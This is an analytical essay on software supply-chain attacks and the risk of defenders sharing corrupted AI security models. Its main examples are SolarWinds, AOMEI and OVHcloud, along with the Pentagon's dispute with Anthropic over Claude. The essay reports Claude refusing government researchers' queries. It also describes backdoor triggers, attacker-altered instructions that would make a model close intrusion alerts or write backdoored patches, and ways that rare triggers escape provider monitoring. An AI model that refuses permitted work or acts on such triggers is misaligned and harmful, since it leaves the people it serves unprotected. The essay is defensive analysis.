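The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made a different complaint about Anthropic. The dispute began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), which draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. On 3 March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws and barred its products from defence contracts.

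The government argued that Anthropic could manipulate the software and that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, possibly causing deaths. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on two episodes. In one, Claude turned down questions from researchers who worked for a government agency. In the other, Anthropic complained that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

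Anthropic disputed the finding that it was a risk. It also argued that the law required malicious intent, which the department had not found, and that the designation punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government use, after deployment. The appeals court still considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the court's reasoning more broadly, saying that the model's training could constrain military work even if Anthropic had no access afterwards.

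Kaspersky could direct its software to install another program on a customer's computer. In Anthropic's case, the risk that the court accepted was that a model would decline work or do less of it. A vendor also has less power when customers can refuse its updates than when the updates install themselves.

The government's argument still has some force. A model's training affects what it will do when it is needed, and a customer who depends on it for urgent work can't change what it refuses to do. Merrow would have a similar problem if its provider decided that isolating computers was no longer an acceptable use. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, so the customer could plan around them or buy another product, which it couldn't do in response to a backdoor it didn't know about.

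Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If a government can exclude a supplier over its terms of use, other customers have reason to ask what else it might press that supplier to change. The Pentagon's demand here concerned its own use, and none of these accounts describes a request to change what other customers receive.

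### Where the litigation stands

Two courts have reached opposite results on the same facts. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California struck down the designation under one law, whose definition covers sabotage by an "adversary", and issued a permanent injunction. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law's definition of supply chain risk covers manipulation by "any person". The majority read it as not requiring hostile intent, but the dissenting judge disagreed. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C.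 Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) summarises the resulting test as whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. This makes "supply chain risk" a much broader category than supply-chain compromise, which requires an attacker.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law written for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full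 court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since the full court rarely rehears anything. In the meantime, the upheld designation stays in force for defence contracts, and the California injunction still blocks the other designation.

### Control, data and availability

A corrupted provider can control a customer's systems mainly when its code runs on them or when the customer's software automatically acts on the provider's answers.

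| Case | What it made possible | Control of customers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM releases, 2026 | Running code, stealing credentials, potentially altering traffic | Yes, where the malicious version ran |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Copying business records and any passwords in them | Only through a password that still worked |
| Mythos Preview access, 2026 | Using a restricted model | No |
| Dishonest trainer | Choosing the answer to certain inputs | Only as far as the harness acts on answers |
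| Kaspersky under Russian pressure | Installing programs, taking data, withholding updates | Yes, though no such attack is publicly confirmed |
| Anthropic and ClaudeGov | Training a model to refuse work, offering updates | Not the basis of the ruling, which concerned limits on use |

Exposed data that includes credentials can give an attacker control within hours, as the attacker's tests of stolen Amazon keys in October showed. The customer can prevent this only by replacing the credentials first.

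Withdrawing a service gives an attacker no control, but the effect on customers depends on how they receive the product. After the ban, Kaspersky's program could still run on US computers with increasingly outdated detection data. Model weights that a company has downloaded also keep working. A hosted model can become unavailable immediately, and Merrow's alerts would then wait for a person to read them.

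Merrow's harness can only isolate a machine or leave it connected, so someone who controlled the model's answers could not install a program or read a file on Merrow's network. But they could keep an intruder's computer online or cut off all 4,000 machines one after another.

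## Whether a shared defensive AI model is the same weakness at larger scale

In its strong form, the claim that a shared defensive AI model would repeat SolarWinds at larger scale needs six premises:

1. Many defenders depend on a few models.
2. An attacker can corrupt one of those models, or the service that delivers it.
3. The corruption works at many different customers.
4. The model has enough authority to cause an intrusion.
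5. Nobody notices in time.
6. The attacker can automate the follow-up.

An attacker could do serious harm without automating the follow-up, as the SolarWinds attackers did when they hacked fewer than 100 customers by hand. But if few defenders shared a model, or the corruption worked at only a handful of them, the attack would be no larger than many ordinary break-ins.

### The dispute about monoculture

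In 2003, security researchers argued over a similar claim about Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and called this a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, had recently spread through huge numbers of Windows machines because nearly all of them had the same flaws. Spare computers help against a worm only if they are a different kind that doesn't have the same flaw.

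Critics replied that Windows computers differ more than this suggests. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that companies came through the Blaster worm fairly well if they had installed available fixes, or ran firewalls on individual machines as well as at the edge of the network. Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later accepted much of this. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) noted that the Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%.

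Diversity also costs money. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design fault grounding one of them. Schneier added that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert people.

The Storm figure is a poor guide to what a corrupted model would do. A worm has to break into each computer, so a firewall or an installed patch can stop it, whereas a corrupted model's customers connect to it themselves and act on its answers.

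Geer and colleagues also discussed computers that are unique and indispensable, such as those that handle emergency calls. These are easy to identify, so a society can concentrate its defences around them, given enough people and training. A hosted model resembles these computers more than Windows does. It runs under one company's control, so by this reasoning it should be easier to guard than millions of desktop computers. But if its defences failed, the harm could spread as widely as the harm from a worm.

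### Which models defenders use

The evidence that many defenders use a few AI providers comes mostly from the providers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gives selected organisations access to the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. The 11 launch partners in April included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, as well as the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme added about 150 more in June, many of them vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

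OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, is larger. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September, and more than 35 products and services in which other companies use OpenAI's cyber models. One organisation may have several workspaces, so the number of organisations may be lower. OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, which it wants defenders to use within six months. It will give priority to water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. These customers are also the least able to test a model or pay for a second one.

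OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists 16 security companies and how each uses OpenAI's models. CrowdStrike uses them to assess cloud risks, Elastic to sort alerts and Zscaler to reconstruct attacks. Merrow Freight could buy from both Elastic and Zscaler, think it was getting two independent opinions, and depend on OpenAI for both.

Some large vendors work with more than one provider. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had joined a related programme by April. Five of them, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were also Glasswing partners. These five may find it easier than Merrow to switch models if one turns out to be corrupted.

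None of these figures is a market share. The announcements don't give the proportion of alerts or patches that pass through any one model, or the number of a vendor's customers who use the AI feature. Cisco was still "validating" the models for its scanners. CrowdStrike's entry covers one feature for cloud customers, not all of Falcon, the product that caused the 2024 outage.

Having access to a model is also different from depending on it. Losing access for a week would matter little to a bank that has Mythos scan its code every few months, but it would matter a lot to a company that has replaced its night shift with a model. The premise therefore holds in the weak sense that a few providers supply many defenders, but it is unknown how many of those defenders would be helpless without them.

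### Guarded providers and cheaper routes

Attackers have corrupted extensions and gateways used with AI models, and researchers have planted backdoors in small models by poisoning their training data. No case of altered weights at a major provider has been publicly confirmed. One possible reason is that a few rich companies can guard their systems better than thousands of smaller ones could.

Schneier took this side in 2010. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to invest in protecting existing infrastructure. For an AI provider, that infrastructure extends beyond its own premises. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and outside models that AI developers build on. Attackers can also get in through contractors, gateways and training companies, as the breaches at LiteLLM and Fireworks AI showed.

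Another possible reason is that attackers have had easier options. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The participants believed that attackers most often got in by exploiting administrators' mistakes in setting up machines, rather than flaws in the software itself. A single configuration prepared by experts would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also make every machine vulnerable to the same software flaws.

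The workshop recommended going ahead, but warned that attackers would then change their methods. A hostile state is unlikely to use subtle attacks while obvious ones work, so Schneider's report cautions against predicting future attacks from current ones.

A defensive model could cause the same shift. If it helps fix enough ordinary flaws, attackers will have fewer easy ways in, and corrupting the model will become more attractive. Easy ways in still existed in November 2026, when criminals broke into more than 19,000 servers through one known flaw. These easier options are a good reason to doubt that attackers are corrupting major models now, but a weaker reason to expect that they never will.

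An attacker may not need to corrupt anything. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn bad shortcuts by themselves, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker might exploit these like planted triggers. If a shared model learned to always treat alerts about backup software as harmless, an intruder could imitate backup software at every company that used the model. This would exploit a flaw rather than compromise the supply chain, but a shared model would spread the risk in much the same way.

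### Will the same corruption work everywhere?

In the poisoning experiments, some triggers worked far more reliably than others, and customers' systems vary more than a laboratory's. Darktrace combines OpenAI's models with its own analysis of behaviour, and Proofpoint combines them with its own security data. Each vendor's harness determines which parts of an alert reach the model, so a trigger in a file name might reach it in one product but not in another. Customers of the same provider may also use different models. OpenAI, for example, offers its mainline models for common defensive work and specialised ones for more sensitive tasks.

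These differences would reduce the working share in the formula for intrusions. Suppose 10,000 firms use one provider, and 60% of them use the affected model. If the trigger survives the harness at half of those 6,000 firms, and the model obeys it at 80% of the remaining 3,000, the corruption works at 2,400 firms. The variety would protect about three-quarters of the customers, but 2,400 is far more than the number of companies that the spies behind SolarWinds or CCleaner pursued.

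An attacker targeting one company needs the trigger to work only there. They might buy the product that company uses and test the trigger in advance, much as the cPGuard attacker studied a free trial. Someone who can change the provider's standing instructions may not need an exact trigger. They could tell the model in plain words to treat anything involving a certain supplier as harmless, and the model might follow that instruction however each vendor formats its alerts.

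### A model that only judges alerts

A model acts only through its harness, so its authority depends on what each customer's harness allows. Suppose Merrow's model reads 3,000 alerts a day, closes most of them as harmless and passes 30 to the company's analysts. It can't isolate a computer or change a setting.

Even if its answers are corrupted, the model in this version does not have the authority to let anyone into Merrow's network. But it can help an intruder who has already got in with a stolen password. If the intruder sets off eight alerts while looking for the customer database, the model can close all eight. FireEye's investigation, which found the SolarWinds backdoor, began when staff checked an alert about an employee's second phone. If a model had closed that alert, staff would have missed the clue.

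Suppose an attacker tries to break into 100 of the model's customers, whose defenders would normally stop 60 of the attempts in time. If the model hides every alert and the defenders have no other warning, all 100 attempts succeed, 60 of them because of the model. The attacker still has to find a way into each company, since the model doesn't start the intrusions. Hiding the alerts does the most harm to customers whose defences normally work, because the others would have missed the intruder anyway.

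Human approval gives little protection when a model wrongly dismisses a threat. According to OpenAI's list, analysts review the fixes suggested through Sophos' service, people approve those from Zscaler, and humans control Proofpoint's recommended next steps. These checks can stop a model from taking a harmful action, but they don't recover an alert the model has already closed unless someone also reviews closed alerts.

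### A model that writes patches

Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. Now suppose the corrupted model writes patches for Merrow's booking software. Someone reports a flaw, and the model writes a patch that fixes it but also removes a password check from a rarely used page. Merrow's tests pass because they cover only the reported flaw and failures in normal use.

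The model never touched a live system. Merrow's own pipeline built and installed the patched program, so the patch got whatever permissions the booking software had. The harm at Merrow is limited to its own systems. If a software vendor accepted such a patch, it would sign the result and send it to every customer as an ordinary update. A model that can only suggest code could then reach more systems than one that can switch off computers.

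The attacker would have to find out which products contained the new hole. That is fairly easy with open-source software, where anyone can read the patches, and harder when the code is private. The model would also have to insert a suitable hole into code the attacker had never seen. The poisoning experiments have not shown that this is possible.

People also review many of these fixes, and they do it slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic's public register listed 7,349 of them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 5,276 as valid and unique, and only 217 of those had a recorded fix. The figure of 217 may leave out fixes that partners made in their private code. In October, Anthropic blamed the backlog on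 limited human capacity to validate findings.

That bottleneck protects users against a bad patch, but it also leaves known flaws open, so everyone involved has a reason to remove it. Anthropic has already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. His checks are a useful example of human review, but he did some of them with Anthropic's own scanner, though he used other tools as well. If the same corrupted model wrote a patch and then reviewed it, the review would offer little protection.

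### A model that can change live systems

The authority premise is most plausible when the model can change live systems. In June, Anthropic named automated threat detection and response as a possible use for models like Mythos Preview. OpenAI says the security company Abnormal uses OpenAI's models to investigate and respond to suspicious accounts and AI agents "at machine speed".

Merrow's present harness can only isolate computers. If the company also let the model change firewall rules and run scripts as an administrator, so that it could clean infected machines at night, the corrupted model could open Merrow's database server to the internet or run an attacker's script on all 4,000 computers. The attacker would gain roughly what the false cPGuard update gave its author, without having to break into Merrow first.

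The objection that a model acts only through its harness is correct, but how much that limits the risk depends on what the customer allows. Merrow could forbid scripts, but it allows them because an approval that takes an hour is useless against an attack that takes ten minutes. The vendors' short descriptions don't list the exact commands their models can give, so outsiders can't count how many customers have accepted this risk.

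### Who would notice?

A provider can see requests from many customers, which gives it a large advantage over the victims of earlier attacks. If 300 companies send alerts containing the same odd folder name and the model classifies them all as harmless, the provider might notice the pattern. But to do so, it has to keep the requests, have permission to examine them and look for that kind of pattern.

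A careful spy would leave little evidence. If 10,000 firms each send 3,000 alerts a day, the provider receives 900 million in a month. A spy who uses the trigger at 40 firms, with ten alerts at each, adds 400 alerts, or about one in every 2.25 million.

The provider can also reverse a change quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and customers don't have to install anything, whereas Orion customers each had to update their own servers. But the provider needs a clean version to go back to, and if a backdoor came from training data used for years, the previous model may have it too.

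Even large changes in a model's answers can be hard to trace. Business Today's *AI’s Weakest Link* cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no attack and no published list of changes. The article adds that when three parts of an AI system change within the same fortnight, customers' monitoring may not show which one made the answers worse. An attacker's change could be mistaken for this kind of ordinary decline.

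A backdoor could therefore plausibly go unnoticed if the attacker used it rarely, but much less plausibly if the attacker used it against thousands of customers at once, unless the attacker needed only a few hours.

### Automating the follow-up

The attackers behind earlier quiet campaigns worked by hand, and they may have pursued so few customers partly because skilled labour was scarce. AI can now do some of that work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown software flaws, nearly all without human guidance, and wrote many of the programs that exploit them. In one case it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine.

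An intruder often needs to do that after getting into a company. But Anthropic developed the model, and its account describes research on software, not an intrusion into a company that was trying to stop it. The November 2026 attack on 19,000 servers provides evidence from real victims. In that attack, the criminals used AI for the kind of selection that the CCleaner attackers seem to have done themselves.

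Together these cases make automated follow-up credible, but they don't show one system carrying out every step inside thousands of different companies. An automated intruder would sometimes fail on unfamiliar networks, but even if it failed at most companies, it could still succeed at more of them than any of the spies did. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

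Automation would help thieves and saboteurs more than spies, who would still risk discovery at every company. If software attacked all 10,000 companies within the same hour, a warning from the first victim would come too late for most of the others.

### A calculation for 10,000 firms

Sharing a model could reduce the number of breaches and still make a catastrophe possible. Suppose 10,000 firms use separate security tools, and each has a 2% chance of a breach each year. If the breaches are independent, the expected number is 200 a year, and the total will almost always be between 150 and 250.

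The firms then switch to one shared AI tool. It is better than their old tools, so each firm's individual risk falls to 0.5%. But there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a common failure, in which an attacker corrupts the tool and gains access to every firm. If f is the share of firms that the attacker follows up in a common failure, the expected number of breaches a year is:

0.995 × 50 + 0.005 × [10,000f + 50 × (1 − f)] = 50 + 49.75f

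The first term covers the years without a common failure. The bracketed term covers the years with one, when the attacker breaches the firms they follow up on and the remaining firms still face their individual risk.

| Arrangement | Breaches in a normal year | Breaches in a common-failure year | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | 200 | Does not apply | 200 |
| Shared tool, attacker follows up 1% | 50 | About 150 | About 50 |
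| Shared tool, attacker follows up 100% | 50 | 10,000 | About 100 |

If the attacker follows up on 1% of the firms, even the shared tool's worst year, one with a common failure, is better than a normal year with separate tools. It becomes worse only if the attacker follows up on more than about 1.5% of the firms. The SolarWinds attackers followed up on less than 0.6%.

With 100% follow-up, the average is still half of what it was, but in about one year in 200, 10,000 breaches happen at once. The chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 5%. Simultaneous breaches are worse than the same number spread over fifty years, but the average doesn't reflect this. If specialists could help 500 firms at a time and each job took a month, the last firms would wait 19 months for help.

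The result depends heavily on how good the shared tool is. If it reduced each firm's individual risk only from 2% to 1.5%, the average with full follow-up would be about 199, so the firms would have accepted the risk of a catastrophe for almost no reduction in the average. The result also depends on the chance of a common failure. With the original individual risk of 0.5% and full follow-up, sharing becomes worse on average once that chance exceeds about 1.5% a year. Nobody has the data to estimate it for a real provider.

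The comparison also makes the separate tools look safer than they are, because it treats their breaches as independent. Firms with different scanners may use the same open-source libraries, and a compromise that began at Trivy could harm a Checkmarx customer.

If the firms are split equally between two shared tools, each with its own 0.5% annual chance of a common failure, the average number of firms hit per year stays the same with full follow-up. Failures come about twice as often but hit 5,000 firms instead of 10,000. Both tools would fail in the same year only about once in 40,000 years.

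That last figure is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks. Cowan (2003) argued in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, that an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. Someone with the money and staff to corrupt one provider might then corrupt the next, and poisoned training data could affect both at once.

It also matters whether the firms divide the two tools between them or all use both. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, warned that diversity reduces the risk of one catastrophic failure but gives attackers more targets. If Merrow let both tools run scripts on its computers, an attacker could get in by corrupting either one.

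## Detecting a compromise and limiting its damage

Whether a company relies on one security supplier or two, it can try to detect a corrupted product sooner, or arrange its systems to limit the harm the product does before then. Each protective measure would have stopped some of the attacks described so far and had no effect on others. Each also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking.

### How long, and who noticed

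| Product | Exposure window | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud's command-line tool, 2026 | 94 minutes | A customer whose builds failed |
| AOMEI Backupper, 2026 | 5 to 10 minutes at a time, between April and July | A security company's software on two customers' machines |
| DAEMON Tools, 2026 | Nearly a month | Kaspersky, a security company |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | About ten weeks of downloads, unnoticed for almost nine months | FireEye, a customer |
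| QuickFox, 2025–26 | At least nine months | Fortinet, a security company |

The compromises that went undetected for a long time were those in which the attackers were selective about their targets. Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026) reports several thousand attempted infections through validly signed installers for DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images, but further malicious programs on only about a dozen machines. QuickFox is a VPN, a program that reroutes internet traffic, for Chinese users abroad. The Hacker News' *QuickFox Supply Chain Attack Delivers FDMTP Backdoor via Trojanized Windows Installer* (2026) explains that the code added to its installer stopped if the gaming program Steam was running, and continued only if it found something like a developer's tool or a cryptocurrency wallet.

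Attacks on open-source packages tend to end sooner. *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's guidance on these attacks, calls them noisy (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026). In March 2026, for instance, the package registry npm removed malicious versions of axios, a component with more than 100 million weekly downloads, within three hours.

In all five cases in the table, the warning came from outside the vendor. The table understates how often vendors catch tampering, because a vendor that catches it before release has no incident to announce. Still, the cases show that detection depends heavily on outsiders having something to examine. In March 2024 a Microsoft developer found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual, according to OVHcloud's *Backdoor in xz/liblzma (CVE-2024-3094)*. He was able to inspect the library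 itself. Customers of a hosted AI model could not investigate it in the same way, because they receive only its answers.

### AOMEI Backupper: altered for minutes at a time

AOMEI makes disk backup and copying software. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly changed configuration files on its servers and restored the originals five to ten minutes later. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* reports that the backup program fetches these files periodically to look for updates and promotional messages.

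One file specified which package the program should download and which checksum, or hash, to expect. The attackers substituted the address and checksum of their own package, so the download passed the check. A second file controlled pop-up messages, and the attackers used it to open a page in an invisible window. The page started a program that Google's researchers call CROSSROAD.

CROSSROAD stopped if the computer was in China, if it couldn't determine the computer's location, or if it found certain security products. Otherwise it installed Radmin, a genuine commercial remote-control program, and a backdoor that ran every three hours. Then CROSSROAD deleted itself.

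On 28 May, ManageEngine's endpoint detection software, which records what programs do on each computer, logged AOMEI Backupper installing Radmin on two customers' machines in different countries. Both customers had set the software to record suspicious activity without blocking it. One of them raised the alarm ten days later, on 7 June, and ManageEngine told AOMEI the same day.

AOMEI first said that someone had altered the files on their way to the customers. ManageEngine's researchers disagreed, because the two machines were on unrelated networks and had both downloaded the files over encrypted connections from AOMEI's own addresses. But when the researchers downloaded the files themselves, they got clean copies. They found a matching malicious program on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, and began monitoring AOMEI's servers continuously.

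No one caught the servers delivering a malicious version until 16 July. AOMEI replied that its initial review had found no evidence of a breach. Google and Mandiant recorded another alteration on 20 July, and on 29 July AOMEI said it had taken corrective action. Nobody has disclosed how the attackers got into the servers.

IlSoftware.it's *AOMEI Backupper compromesso* points out that a daily check can easily miss such short alterations. A single check at a random time has a 0.7% chance of falling within a ten-minute window that day, whereas checks every five minutes would catch it. Short windows also limit how many computers the attackers reach. If each customer's computer checked in once an hour (a hypothetical interval), one ten-minute window would reach about 17% of those online, and twenty windows at unrelated times would reach about 97%.

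The number of victims is unknown, but the confirmed ones are in 11 countries and include telecommunications companies and universities. Even computers that blocked CROSSROAD may have leaked a hash of the user's password, because on 20 July the attackers also used the pop-up channel to make machines log in to a server they controlled. This did not require running a malicious program. Correcting the server does not remove the backdoor from computers that already have it.

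ManageEngine's software might have stopped the installation if the customers had let it block what it found suspicious, but that setting would sometimes block an administrator who wanted Radmin. AOMEI could have prevented the attack by signing the configuration files with a key kept off the server, as TUF recommends. The checksum did not help because anyone who could change the package's address could also change the checksum.

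### OVHcloud: release files that the pipeline never saw

OVHcloud is a French cloud company that publishes a command-line tool for managing its services. On 19 October 2026 an attacker replaced the tool's release files on GitHub with a program that collects secrets. Bisi (2026) notes in *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* that the source repository and the build pipeline were clean.

The attacker used the account of a contributor to OVHcloud's documentation who also had permission to change the tool's repository. In 25 minutes they replaced the files of five versions released between April and September, according to Clubic's *OVHcloud : un pirate a glissé un logiciel espion dans plusieurs versions*. They also rewrote the published list of checksums to match the new files. OVHcloud's pipeline tests each version when it builds it, but the attacker uploaded the files directly to finished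 releases, so no test ran on them. The chief executive, Octave Klaba, explained that the company had not turned on GitHub's option for immutable releases, according to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub*.

One customer had recorded the hash of a release file in its own pipeline. Its builds began to fail as soon as the file changed, and it reported the problem publicly. OVHcloud removed the files at 16:21, 94 minutes after the first replacement. A customer who checked a download against OVHcloud's own list of hashes would have found a match, because the attacker could edit that list but not the hash stored in the first customer's pipeline.

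Customers who built the tool from source code or used OVHcloud's Docker image were safe. Nobody outside OVHcloud has analysed the malicious program, because the company deleted the files before anyone could archive them. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks such attacks, found that someone had controlled the contributor's account for about seven months, but it only inferred a link between that person and the October attacker.

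### Fixed hashes and parallel builds

A fixed hash recorded before the attack would also have protected pipelines from the moved Trivy tags. A fixed hash would not have helped Orion's customers, who would have recorded the hash of a file that already contained the backdoor. The drawback is that someone has to approve and enter a new hash for every update.

A stricter measure is an allow-list, which lets pipelines use only approved actions. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, had allowed any action from a creator that GitHub marked as verified. After the Trivy attack, it disabled all of those actions. Its *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) warned that builds might fail and that projects would have to request approval for the actions they needed.

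In 2021 SolarWinds said it had begun building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results to detect tampering during a build. To go unnoticed, SUNSPOT would have had to make the same change in all three. The method works only if the same source code always produces the same output, and it takes about three times the computing. It also fails if one stolen administrator account gives access to all three environments.

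Parallel builds would not have protected OVHcloud's customers, because the attacker replaced the files after the build. They also would not stop an attacker who changes the source, since all three environments would build the same malicious code. They work poorly for AI models too. Two training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, so a difference would not indicate tampering, and training a large model three times would be extremely expensive.

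### Wait for others, or patch at once?

Companies can also wait before installing new releases. Vanderlee and Carrera report that since July 2026, GitHub's updating tool, Dependabot, has by default waited three days before proposing a new version. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases of axios, Trivy and LiteLLM, which defenders withdrew within hours. Similarly, the backdoored versions of xz reached only the Linux distributions that adopt new software fastest.

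Waiting to install new releases would not have helped against the compromises of Orion, DAEMON Tools or QuickFox, which went unnoticed for weeks or months. At OVHcloud, a rule based on release date would have accepted the malicious files because the versions were weeks or months old. The Python package registry PyPI has closed a similar gap by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old.

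A delay is still useful when everyone adopts it, because security companies examine new packages as they appear, without using them for real work, and the delay gives them time to do so. It is less effective, though, because early users also discover problems. The developer who found the xz backdoor, for example, was running one of the fast-moving distributions.

The main drawback of waiting to install updates is that known flaws stay unfixed for longer. On 4 October 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in AhsayCBS, a backup management program. TechRadar's *Hackers turn business backup servers into crypto mines after sneaking malware* reports that attackers began using them three days later and had targeted at least five organisations by 8 October. If the fix came out with the disclosure, a company that waited three days would have installed it on the day the attacks began.

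Invented numbers for Merrow Freight show how the two risks compare. Suppose it installs 200 updates a year, one update in 10,000 is malicious, and defenders always discover a malicious update within three days. Suppose also that five of the 200 updates fix flaws that attackers start to exploit within those three days, and that each of these flaws has a 2% chance of letting attackers in while Merrow waits to install the fix.

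| Merrow's rule | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Install everything at once | About 2% |
| Wait three days for everything | About 10% |
| Wait, but install the five urgent fixes at once | About 0.05% |

The third rule is by far the best, but it depends on recognising which fixes are urgent. An attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so Merrow would need confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a government warning about the flaw.

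A vendor can also release an update in stages, starting with a small share of customers. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of machines and paused, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A short trial can miss a backdoor that stays inactive at first, and SUNBURST's initial delay would have outlasted a one-week trial. An attacker who controls the update channel may be able to skip the stages, as the OVHcloud attacker skipped the tests.

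### Credentials that open less

In February 2026 hackerbot-claw, the account behind the first theft at Trivy, also attacked the monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, is Datadog's report of the attack. On 27 February the account proposed a change to a public repository, with a command hidden in a file name. Datadog's automated reviewer, which uses a language model, flagged the proposal within a minute. The command failed. Eighteen minutes later the account tried again. The reviewer flagged this attempt too, but the command ran in Datadog's pipeline.

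Quick detection therefore didn't prevent the attack. The pipeline's restricted access limited the damage. Its credential allowed it to write to the repository, but company-wide rules stopped it from changing the main branch, altering version tags or approving its own proposals, and it held no important secrets. The attacker added a separate branch containing a harmless change. At Trivy, a similar weakness had exposed a token that could change almost everything.

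These measures mostly require engineers' time. Datadog had to find and remove unused secrets in thousands of repositories and replace long-lived credentials with ones that its systems create for a single job. Short-lived credentials would have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM at its first step, because the attacker started with a key that had been public in May. They help less against an attacker who acts quickly. At Trivy, the stolen token was first used 19 minutes after the theft.

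The measure also has to keep working after the first clean-up. The update channel of the text editor Notepad++ remained compromised for roughly six months, partly because some credentials still worked after the first response, according to DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* (2026). Some credentials also still worked after the first response at Trivy and Checkmarx.

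### Would a firewall have stopped SolarWinds?

Senator Ron Wyden asked CISA in 2021 whether victims could have neutralised the Orion backdoor by blocking outgoing connections from their Orion servers. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that these servers did not need to contact unknown machines on the internet. In a letter of 3 June, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware, and said it had found no further intrusion at the victims it had seen whose firewalls did this.

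CISA cautioned that the measure doesn't work against every kind of intrusion, and that some agencies may be unable to use it because their work requires outside connections. CISA also thought that dictating firewall settings to the whole government would be impractical. SC Magazine reported that security experts disputed the measure, saying that blocking outgoing traffic alone would not have protected organisations.

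Both positions can be right. The firewall would have stopped this version of SUNBURST, which had to open a web connection to receive commands. Attackers who expected such firewalls would have designed a different attack. The Trivy script could upload stolen data to GitHub, which a GitHub pipeline must be able to reach, and the cPGuard script used the vendor's licensing server.

The measure works best as a list of permitted destinations. Such a list would probably have stopped AOMEI Backupper from downloading the malicious package, which came from addresses outside AOMEI's control. It would not protect against a corrupted hosted model, because the harmful answers arrive over the one connection the customer must leave open.

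### What a signature on a model shows

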